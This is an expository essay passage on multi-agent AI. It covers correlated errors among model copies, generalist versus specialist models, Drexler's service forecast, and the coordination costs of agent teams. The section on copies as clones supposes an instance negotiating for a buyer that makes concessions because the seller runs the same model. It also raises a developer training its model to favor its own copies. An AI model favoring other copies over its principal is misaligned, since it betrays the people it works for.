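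Agents are still poor at building on long experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests them on 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels that build on earlier ones. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with its Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished only 23.3% of the tasks. All the systems had fixed weights and learned by keeping notes. An agent may also fail because the work is too hard, so *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a system improves over the same model without accumulated experience. In its tests, agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems built to manage memory did worse than those that simply kept past records in view.

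Changing a deployed agent's weights creates another problem, because new learning can overwrite old learning. Researchers described this in neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. For example, a model might have a single weight w that multiplies its input, with task A needing w = 2 and task B needing w = 4. Training on A and then on B leaves w at 4, so the model can no longer do A. Training on both together leaves w at 3, which is off by 1 for each task instead of by 2 for A. Real models have billions of weights and can fit many tasks at once, but training on new work can still change weights that older skills depend on.

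Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into each update, or by leaving the main weights alone and training a small set of additional ones for each task. Mixing requires them to keep suitable examples. Separate additions protect old skills, but the instances that use them no longer have identical weights, and combining several additions brings back Hanson's merging problem. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a system that updates an agent's weights from its own work, notes that each real situation happens only once, so the agent has to generalize from a few examples.

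### When every copy makes the same mistake

A thousand copies can do a thousand different jobs at once, but they don't provide a thousand independent opinions. If N estimates vary equally and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0, this is N, and with ρ = 1 it is 1, however many copies give their opinion.

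*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they make rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were about as informative as 1.1 independent estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591. By the same calculation, 30 different models would be about as informative as 1.7 independent estimates.

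Most of a model's error on a question is the same each time it answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) estimates that this shared part accounts for 87% of the mean squared error in one test. Averaging the copies' answers can remove at most the remaining 13%, however many copies there are.

Some of this correlation comes from questions that are hard for everybody. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separated out this effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by having three copies of a model predict a teammate's behavior. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5, all three copies were wrong at once 1.66 times as often as the model's accuracy and the difficulty of the teammates would predict. Two weaker models showed no such excess, so copies of a better model don't necessarily make a safer committee.

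Different models often make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When they were wrong, more accurate models agreed with each other more often, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5% correctly, even though at least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of them.

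*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

The pattern isn't universal. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared models' scores on four optimization problems and found little or negative correlation on three of them. This measures whether models do well on the same runs, not whether they choose the same wrong answer. A varied set of models may be more useful when a problem has many possible solutions and a computer can check which is best than when the models have to vote on an answer.

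Shared errors can also harm people outside the group. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had unrelated preferences, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Even a competitive market of separate employers can therefore end up with many of the drawbacks of a single decision maker.

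### Are copies like clones?

AI instances with identical weights resemble cells in a clone, whose relatedness to one another is 1. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors such a cell giving up one unit of reproduction whenever a clone-mate gains more than one.

For AI instances, the equivalent of r is how much one instance values another's success, and identical model weights don't determine it. An instance's behavior also depends on its instructions, its memory and its principal, the person or company it works for. An instance working only for its own principal would not spend $1 of its budget to save another company's instance $3, though a clone-mate would make the equivalent trade.

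| | Same principal | Rival principals |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | one company's copies on one project | both sides of a negotiation using one model |
| Different weights | one company using two developers' models | two companies using different models |

An instance's weights mostly determine what it can do, while its principal strongly influences what it tries to achieve. A reader's comment on Ngo's essay lists several degrees of similarity between instances, from exact duplicates, to instances with the same weights but separate memories, to models with different designs. Exact duplicates can become less alike as their memories grow.

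Instances of a model resemble clones in some respects more than others. Training gives them some of the same habits and limits, which may persist whatever their principals ask for. The developer's master copy of the weights also resembles the germ cells that some animals set aside early in development, since new instances are copied from it and not from other running instances. What an instance writes in its notes is lost when the notes are, unless the developer or user passes it on. Pooled learning breaks this separation by feeding the experience of working instances back into the master copy, so the developer has to rely on tests to keep out harmful changes.

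Selection also works differently on AI models than on cells. A cell in a clone promotes copies of its genes by helping the rest of the body, while a commercial model's weights spread when customers choose to use it. If an instance negotiating for a buyer made concessions because the seller was using the same model, a buyer who noticed would switch to another developer's model. As long as customers can detect such favoritism and have alternatives, the market favors models whose instances serve their own principals, even against other copies. Without those alternatives, a developer could train its model to favor copies of itself and lose few customers.

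## One general model or many specialized ones

A developer that can run any number of copies of a model still has to decide whether to train one model for law, medicine and programming or a separate model for each field. One model is cheaper if training has economies of scope, as sheep farming does when one flock supplies both wool and mutton.

The term "economies of scope" covers two different savings. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes a single language model that can plan holidays and, with minor changes, check computer code for errors. A summary from Brookings, a think tank, describes one company making several models for less than several companies could. A company with only the second saving would sell a different model to each profession.

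### What shared training saves

*Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024) separates the cost of generic training, which several specialties can share, from the cost of specialized training, which they can't. Suppose generic training costs 100 and each specialty adds 2. Training sixteen specialists from scratch costs 16 × 102 = 1,632, while adapting all of them from one generic model costs 100 + 16 × 2 = 132. The specialists can have different owners, since sixteen companies can each adapt the same published model.

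The best direct test of how much training specialized models should share comes from Apple. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted web text into 16 groups by content. They trained one model on all of it for a while, made 16 copies, and trained each copy further on a single group. A router then sent each question to the copy whose group it most resembled.

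For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of about 720 billion tokens, the calculations favored spending 340 billion on shared training, which left about 24 billion to specialize each copy. Each specialist therefore saw about 364 billion tokens, half of what a single model trained on the whole budget would have seen, yet the specialists did 1.5–2% better on question-answering tests. Specialists of this size that skipped shared training did much worse than either.

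A token of shared training helps all 16 subjects a little, for example by teaching grammar, while a token of specialized training helps only one. Splitting training by subject therefore becomes worthwhile when a specialized token improves its own subject at least 16 times as much as a shared token does. A small model can reach that point because it has limited capacity.

Seto and colleagues trained a tiny model to memorize two phone books, each with 80,000 randomly generated entries. When the books were identical, more joint training was always better. When they shared half their entries or none, and training time was short, accuracy peaked with 20–40% joint training. A single model trained on both books throughout remembered almost nothing. Random phone numbers have no common pattern, so learning one book can't help with the other.

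Larger models needed more shared training before splitting them helped. The largest model that Seto and colleagues split had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, so the result may not hold for the leading models.

### When a specialist is worth its extra cost

A specialist that is smaller than the general model it replaces can recover its training cost by being cheaper to run. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) reports that small vision models pretrained for one environment could outperform general models that took four times as long to run. However, the developer has to repeat the pretraining for each environment. If a specialist costs $300,000 to train and saves $0.003 per request, it breaks even after 100 million requests.

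Some savings come from specializing. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that a general vocabulary needs about 12% more tokens than a clinical one for the same medical text, because it breaks medical words into pieces. A company may also want a specialized model because it has private data that it won't put into a shared one, or because it needs a model that fits on a phone.

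### The early contest in finance and medicine

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, had most of these reasons to build its own model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a training collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The model beat comparable models on financial tasks by wide margins.

Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, a general model, and of small models trained for a single task, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). The scores below are out of 100.

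| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial posts and news | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Finding how companies and people are related | 47 | no result | 56 |
| Answering a series of numerical questions | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat the finance model on three of their four shared tasks, but lost to a small single-task model on three of five. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of specialization. The small models were also brittle. The one that scored 83 at finding names scored 17 when trained on a different kind of text.

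In medicine, the leading specialized model was Med-PaLM 2, a general Google model with further medical training. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to beat it on all nine sets of medical questions they tried. Their method, Medprompt, changes only the instructions given to GPT-4. For each question, it finds similar solved examples, includes GPT-4's explanations of them, and combines the answers from several runs with the options in different orders. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialized model. The method isn't specific to medicine, but it needs a stock of solved questions. The tests were all multiple choice, which is very different from treating patients.

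### Results since 2025

General models have kept gaining on specialist models pretrained for one field. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that general models matched or beat a specialist retinal model ten times their size on three of four eye-scan tasks, and lost only on the hardest. One reason, according to *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), is that general models now learn from so much text that a specialist's vocabulary is less of an advantage. When researchers built ConfliBERT, a model for texts about political conflict, the best general model had learned from only about 3.3 billion tokens.

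Adapting a general model to a field often works well. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of problems in materials research, reports that further training on the subject raised an open 35-billion-parameter model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, statistically tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%. The same project produced both the test and the adapted model, which may have helped the model. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist medical models often beat unadapted general models, but that lightly adapted general models frequently matched or beat the specialists.

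Whether a specialized model outperforms a general one can also depend on which general model a researcher picks. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to detect anxiety in social media posts scored 0.812, narrowly beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but losing to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846).

### Small models for routine work

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues that AI agents should use small models by default and call large ones sparingly. Much of an agent's work is repetitive, such as extracting the same fields from one form after another. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70–175 billion. A developer could log an agent's calls to a large model, group the similar ones, and train a small model on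 each group to replace the large one for those calls. For each group, 10,000–100,000 examples are usually enough.

One objection is that a larger model should do better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. The paper answers that developers can fine-tune the small model and that agents already break hard problems into easy steps. That answer is weaker when choosing the steps is the hard part.

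Another objection is that a specialized model's chips may sit idle more often. Suppose a small model needs a tenth as much computing power per request as a general model, but only one company uses it and its chips are busy 5% of the time. If the general model's chips are busy 50% of the time because many customers share them, the two cost the same per request. Better software for sharing chips among models would reduce this problem. The paper concedes that "the jury is still out" on whether centralized large models will stay cheaper.

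Developers sell families of general models at several sizes and prices, a middle way between one general model and many specialized ones. Anthropic, for example, sells Sonnet as a cheaper alternative to Opus. The versions differ mainly in cost and ability, so a lawyer and a biologist choose from the same list. This is the saving Brookings describes, where one company makes several models, and each model also serves many fields.

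Customers can combine models by routing each task to the one that does it best. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that no model led overall in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 led in web page design, Claude Fable 5 in work on large code repositories, and GPT-5.6 Sol in long professional tasks. On one set of tests, a router that chose between Fable 5 and Sol gained as much as one that always picked the best of all the models. Routing gives customers a reason to keep more than one supplier, but if two general models from rival companies capture the whole benefit, it gives little support to a market of hundreds of narrow ones.

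### Experts inside one model

Specialization can also happen within a single network. An ordinary language model passes every token through the same large blocks of calculation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of these with many smaller blocks, which engineers call experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the highest-scoring few. Their combined output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x),

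where x represents the token, E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts, and g₁ to gₖ are the weights the router gives them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in a layer and uses 8 for each token, so 15 out of every 16 stay idle. The developer gets the capacity of a large model at closer to the running cost of a small one, which is otherwise a specialist's main advantage.

Researchers have mostly not found separate experts for subjects such as mathematics and law in mixture-of-experts models. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared which experts three models relied on for nine subject areas, including mathematics, medicine, and business and law. It scored each pair of subjects by dividing the number of experts they shared by the number that either used. Two subjects that each rely on eight experts and share seven of them score 7/9, or 0.78. The average in all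 three models was about 0.87, so the subjects used nearly the same experts. The shared experts handled reasoning and syntax, while less-used experts held more of the subject knowledge. The method averages over whole subjects, so it could miss an expert that matters for only a few words.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts that perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that one expert typically covers several small, unrelated topics. Topics that rarely come up together interfere less when they share an expert, so grouping unrelated topics can work better than grouping similar ones. Researchers still disagree about how much experts specialize by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for specialization in individual neurons instead.

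There are good reasons for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model not to specialize the way human occupations do. The router chooses experts for each token, and contracts and recipes mostly use the same grammar. Developers also commonly train the router to spread work evenly across experts, while demand for different subjects is uneven. An expert is a specialized part of a single network and is useless without the rest of it, so its specialization is not evidence that separate specialized models would do better.

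### Drexler's forecast of many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI at the time, a single agent pursuing its own goals. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with limited resources and in a limited time. Together, the services would eventually cover every human task, including the development of new services. Drexler writes in his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), that "Automated service development is general intelligence". On this view, a society could have everything a superintelligent agent might offer without building one, and competing providers would not form a single agent.

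There are two main arguments against this forecast. The first is that general agents are more useful. Someone who hires an agent to run a project doesn't have to divide it into services and combine the results. An owner who simply wants more money might also prefer an agent that looks for profit without supervision. The second is that general systems are cheaper to build, because separate services would each have to learn many of the same things.

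The argument about cost still looks strong. Drexler acknowledged four years later that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas one language model can translate, summarize and write code. He added that general ability makes specialization easier, which fits the results from Seto and colleagues and from *FrontierMat*. The argument about usefulness has become stronger too. By 2026 developers were competing to make the best agent for long professional tasks, although Drexler had thought general agents offered no compelling value over services.

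Drexler was more accurate about how companies would use AI. A general model runs as millions of separate sessions for different customers, and each session usually ends when its task does. But Drexler wrongly expected bounded tasks to require narrow systems. The limits on a task are weaker when an agent works for days on a broad instruction, because they then depend largely on what the customer asked for and which tools the agent can use.

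## What coordination costs teams of AI agents

A company with a long project can give it to one AI agent or divide it among several, for example by running copies of a model as researcher, programmer and reviewer. Extra copies are cheap, but the agents still have to divide the work, share their findings and combine their results. This coordination takes time and tokens and causes mistakes, which limits how large a useful team can be even when all the agents have the same goal.

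### How large should a team be?

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a computation that they can do at the same time. The same applies to agents. If p is the share of a task that n agents can do in parallel, Amdahl's law is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose a task takes one agent 100 minutes and p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, is 80%. Ten agents need 20 minutes for the sequential part and 8 for the rest, which makes them about 3.6 times as fast as one. No team, however large, can finish in less than 20 minutes, so the speed-up never exceeds a factor of 5.

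Suppose each team member adds a minute of overhead, 1% of the task, because another agent has to brief it and read its report. Nine agents would take 20 + 8.9 + 9 = 37.9 minutes, about 2.6 times as fast as one agent, and no other team size is faster. A team of 80 would take 101 minutes, longer than one agent. In general, the best size is about √(p/c), where c is the overhead per member as a share of the task. Cutting the overhead to a quarter of a minute would double the best size to about 18.

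Overhead grows faster if every pair of agents has to talk. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and if each pair needs a minute to talk, the best team has only four or five members.

| Team size | Speed-up without overhead | With 1% per member | With 1% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Even at its best size, the team with per-member overhead produces less than a third as much per agent as one agent working alone. In many insect colonies, by contrast, output per member held roughly steady.

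*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight members, and more after that. The team's total token use also kept rising beyond eight. The result is close to the nine in the example only by coincidence, because the example's 1% is invented and tokens per agent don't measure speed.

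### Predicting specialists or generalists

Agents that can all work at once can each do the whole task, while agents that would get in each other's way do better to take different parts. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, turned this into a formula based on Amdahl's law. For two agents, it is

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₘ/sₘ),

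where each f is the share of the total time that one step takes. Each s is 2 if both agents can do that step at the same time and 1 if they have to take turns. S is then the speed-up from having two generalists. If a soup spends half its preparation time in the pot and the kitchen has one pot, S is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or 1.33. With a second pot, S is 2. The lower S is, the more reason the agents have to specialize.

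Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the formula in Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soups as quickly as possible. They trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning in 3,200 kitchens and scored how far the two agents' actions differed, from 0 for the same mix of actions to 1 for no overlap. About three quarters of the pairs scored 0.5 or more. The correlation between S and the score was −0.49, so pairs tended to specialize less where generalists would be faster. In a second experiment, with kitchens of one small size, the correlation was −0.67, and using S to classify pairs as specialist or generalist was 91% accurate.

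In larger kitchens, agents tended to specialize even when generalists should have been faster, perhaps because a narrow role is easier to learn. The fact that a trained team specializes is therefore weak evidence that specialization is efficient. The formula also leaves out coordination costs and assumes equally skilled agents. These agents were game players, not language models, and both received the same reward for every soup, so they shared one goal from the start whether or not they specialized.

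### One agent against four kinds of team

The largest controlled comparison for language models comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the latest covers 260 on six. A configuration is one model working in one design on one benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides a single agent, there were four team designs, usually with three working agents:

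- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
- Centralized agents report to an orchestrator, an extra agent that hands out the work and reviews the results.
- Decentralized agents all talk to one another in rounds of debate.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and some direct talk between the workers.

In the main experiment, all members of a team ran the same model in different roles, so they were in effect copies of one company's model working on one project.

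A team might do better simply because it uses more computation, so Kim and colleagues gave every design the same reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and hybrid teams 44.3, so the budget, if spread evenly, gives a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110.

The total token budgets can't have been equal, though. On average, single agents and centralized teams succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, presumably because their agents exchanged messages, so the comparison if anything favored the teams.

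| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

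In finance, the centralized team did 81% better than a single agent, while in PlanCraft the independent team did 70% worse. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Decentralized teams did best on office tasks (66%) and web search (35%), though by small margins. The last two benchmarks in the table used only 20 tasks per configuration, so any one score there could be off by about 20 percentage points.

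Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can look at operations. A single agent searched these sources one after another and covered less. Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, had a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the only necessary work to the third. In Amdahl's law, p is the share of the work that can be done in parallel, which is high for the financial task and close to zero for the wall. Kim and colleagues measured success rather than speed, so the law fits only loosely, but in both the law and their results, the benefit of adding agents depends on whether the steps must be done in order.

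Larger teams also need more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns to the number of agents n as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The exponent lies between 1, which would make the number of turns proportional to the number of members, and about 2, which would make it proportional to the number of pairs. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but this is a rough guess because the fit rests mostly on teams of three or four. In tests with up to nine agents, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents, and a decentralized team using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer.

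### Do teams multiply errors?

According to Google's summary of *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. The summary defines error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The 17.2 figure can't mean that teams failed 17.2 times as often as single agents, because single agents failed on more than half of the tasks.

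The latest version of the paper separates the extra computation that coordination failures cause from the rate at which tasks fail. The figure of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra computation, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Independent teams, for example, failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%. The estimate of extra computation had no statistically significant link with performance once the analysis allowed for other factors.

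Checking seems to help. Agents in independent teams left out something already established in 24% of cases, compared with 8% for agents with an orchestrator. But more complicated designs create new errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job, affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. An orchestrator that runs the same model as its workers may also miss mistakes that copies of that model tend to share.

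### How well the best design can be predicted

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that estimates success from properties such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and a single agent's success rate. They report that it picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability.

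The equation is much worse at predicting the success rate itself. It explained 51% of the variation in configurations it wasn't fitted to in the first version of the paper and 37% in the latest, or 41% with a better measure of the models' ability. Ability, the number of tools and the number of agents together explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. For each of three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation ranked the hybrid design first, but a centralized or decentralized team beat the hybrid.

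Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to bring little or no benefit. This threshold held in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with one of the two newest benchmarks. They call it their most robust finding, but the statistical support is less clear. In their strictest test, every design still does better on tasks where a single agent does better. But the separate term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents, from which they derived the threshold, is not significant in that test (p = 0.105).

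### Stronger models need less help

The three newer models had the same score for general ability but differed in how well they answered the web questions alone. GPT-5.2 answered 45% correctly alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The best teams scored within two percentage points of each other, so the benefit of a team depended mainly on how well the model did alone.

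*A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) reports a similar pattern with older models. A single agent running OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.932 and a team scored 0.904. With models that don't reason first, the team did slightly better and its results varied less from run to run.

Kim and Liu conclude that smarter models increase the need for teams, if the design is right. The GPT-5.2 result fits this poorly. Kim and Liu could still be right about harder work, because people will give better models longer tasks that a single agent often fails. Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, so the benefit of teams may have shrunk further on the same benchmarks.

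Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why a single agent should have the advantage. They studied questions whose answers require several linked facts. If an agent reads a long document and sends a colleague a summary, the colleague can't learn anything about the document that the summary leaves out. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality. If X is everything the first agent has read, M is its message and Y is the answer to the question, then

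I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about the other. An agent that uses everything it has read perfectly therefore does at least as well as a team with the same reasoning budget.

AI agents overlook details in long texts, and an agent that reads only one section may notice more of it. Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive with single agents when this problem is serious or when the teams use more computation. In their experiments, single agents matched or beat teams once both had the same number of tokens for thinking. Tran and Kiela attribute many of the reported gains from teams to extra computation that earlier comparisons had not counted.

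### What a team spends on reading

That extra computation can be large. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 15 times as many tokens from Anthropic's 2025 account of building a research system in which several Claude agents work together. Anthropic was comparing the system with an ordinary chat, so the figure overstates how many more tokens it uses than a single agent doing the same research. Such a system makes sense when the answer is worth much more than the tokens cost.

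Teams can also save tokens. An agent normally rereads its whole history before each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens over ten steps. If it keeps only a 100-token note from each step, it reads 5,500. Dividing work among agents with short instructions similarly reduces the number of tokens read. In the supply-chain study, the single o4-mini agent used more than three times as many input tokens as the team, because its prompt contained the instructions for every role at every step.

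### Small teams against larger models

If agents with short instructions are economical, several small models might replace one large one. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* The agent team had an orchestrator that planned the work and three helpers that searched the web, ran code and read files, without talking to each other. The scores below are percentages of correct answers when the orchestrator or single agent reasoned before acting.

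| Benchmark | Team of 8-billion-parameter models | One 8-billion model with the same tools | One 32-billion model with the same tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks that need tools) | 23.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6 | 45.5 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts from several texts) | 14.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

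An abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, claims that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single models. In these results, the small team won one comparison with the larger model, tied one and lost three. The win was on AIME, where the team answered 33 of 60 questions correctly and the larger model answered 27. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, averaging 8.5 seconds per question against the larger model's 34.3.

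The mathematics result probably has little to do with division of labor, because the orchestrator didn't call on its helpers on AIME. The team also had a structured memory, which recorded its plan and results in short notes, and the single agents did not. Without this memory, the team's AIME score fell from 55.0 to 36.7, below that of the single 8-billion-parameter model. On GAIA, it fell to 21.8, the same as the single model. The team without memory stayed ahead of the single small model only on GPQA and MuSiQue, by five points on each. These notes may therefore explain much of the team's success, and a single agent could keep them too.

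### Why agent teams fail

Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues approached the problem from the other side in 2025, by reading records of agent teams at work and classifying what went wrong. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks for building teams and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares for a set of just over 200 records:

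- About 42% of failures came from the specification, for example when roles were unclear.
- About 37% came from misalignment between agents, such as breakdowns in communication or conflicting objectives.
- About 21% came from checking, for example when no agent tested the result before the team stopped.

A single agent can also misread an instruction or skip a check, so almost two thirds of these failures could happen without a team. The shares don't measure how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks. They do show that objectives can conflict inside a team that works for one user, since two agents may interpret a vague instruction differently and each pursue its own version.

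Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't remove all these failures, because a badly organized group of capable members can still fail. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier stage of their research, which covered five frameworks and 150 tasks, and reports that clearer roles and better orchestration did not solve the problem on their own.

### Mixing different models

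Most of these teams consist of one model in several roles, but Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on web search. The seven with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than a team made up entirely of the stronger model. The only one that combined two companies' models, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro directing OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 17%, which was 20 points lower. The six without an orchestrator gained 2 points on average, too little to show a real benefit from mixing.

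It is also unclear which member of a mixed team should be the strongest. Kim and colleagues got better results with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one, though by only 2 to 5 points. Żywot and colleagues found that the size of the helpers hardly mattered. With an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned before acting, the GAIA score was 23.0 with 1.7-billion-parameter helpers and 23.6 with 32-billion-parameter helpers. They built their mixed teams from one model family, so they tested differences in size rather than in skills.

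The evidence that mixed teams do worse is weak, since it comes from one cross-company team on one benchmark. If the finding holds, companies have little reason to make their models collaborate closely on one task. Buyers can still benefit from several companies' models without putting them on the same team. In the routing tests described earlier, it helped to send each whole task to whichever of two rival models did it better, and the models didn't need to exchange messages.

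Whether a team used copies or different models, all its members worked for the same user on the same task. They had already merged in the sense that matters for the forecast of fusion, yet they still spent effort on messages, repeated work and misunderstandings. A single agent beating a team at PlanCraft is a reason to keep one project in one session, which each side of a business deal could do with its own agent. Putting two companies' agents under one owner would not remove this overhead, because the agents would still have to tell each other what they know. It could remove work that comes from having different interests, such as bargaining and guarding against cheating, but none of these experiments included agents with rival owners.

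## Where one organization ends and a market begins

Human businesses also have to choose between buying from other companies and doing the work themselves. A car maker, for example, can buy its doors or make them. If owning a supplier is less trouble than dealing with it, companies might be expected to keep buying each other until one firm ran the whole economy. Economists have spent almost ninety years explaining why this doesn't happen. For AI, the question is how many of their reasons depend on the workers being human.

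### Why firms stop growing

In a market, prices direct people's work. If welders earn more in shipbuilding than in construction, some of them move. Inside a firm, a worker changes departments because a manager says so. Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using the market has a cost. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each deal, and economists now call the costs of doing this transaction costs. Long-term contracts are also hard to write when the buyer doesn't yet know what it will need. An employment contract avoids this problem by letting the employer give orders within set limits.

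Coase argued that specialization alone is no reason for specialists to have a common boss, because prices already coordinate their work. He was replying to some economists who thought that firms exist to hold a complicated division of labor together.

He then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He answered that each additional transaction may be harder to organize than the last, and that a manager with more to oversee makes more mistakes about where people and materials are most useful. Large firms may also have to pay more to attract people who would rather work in small ones. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organizing it.

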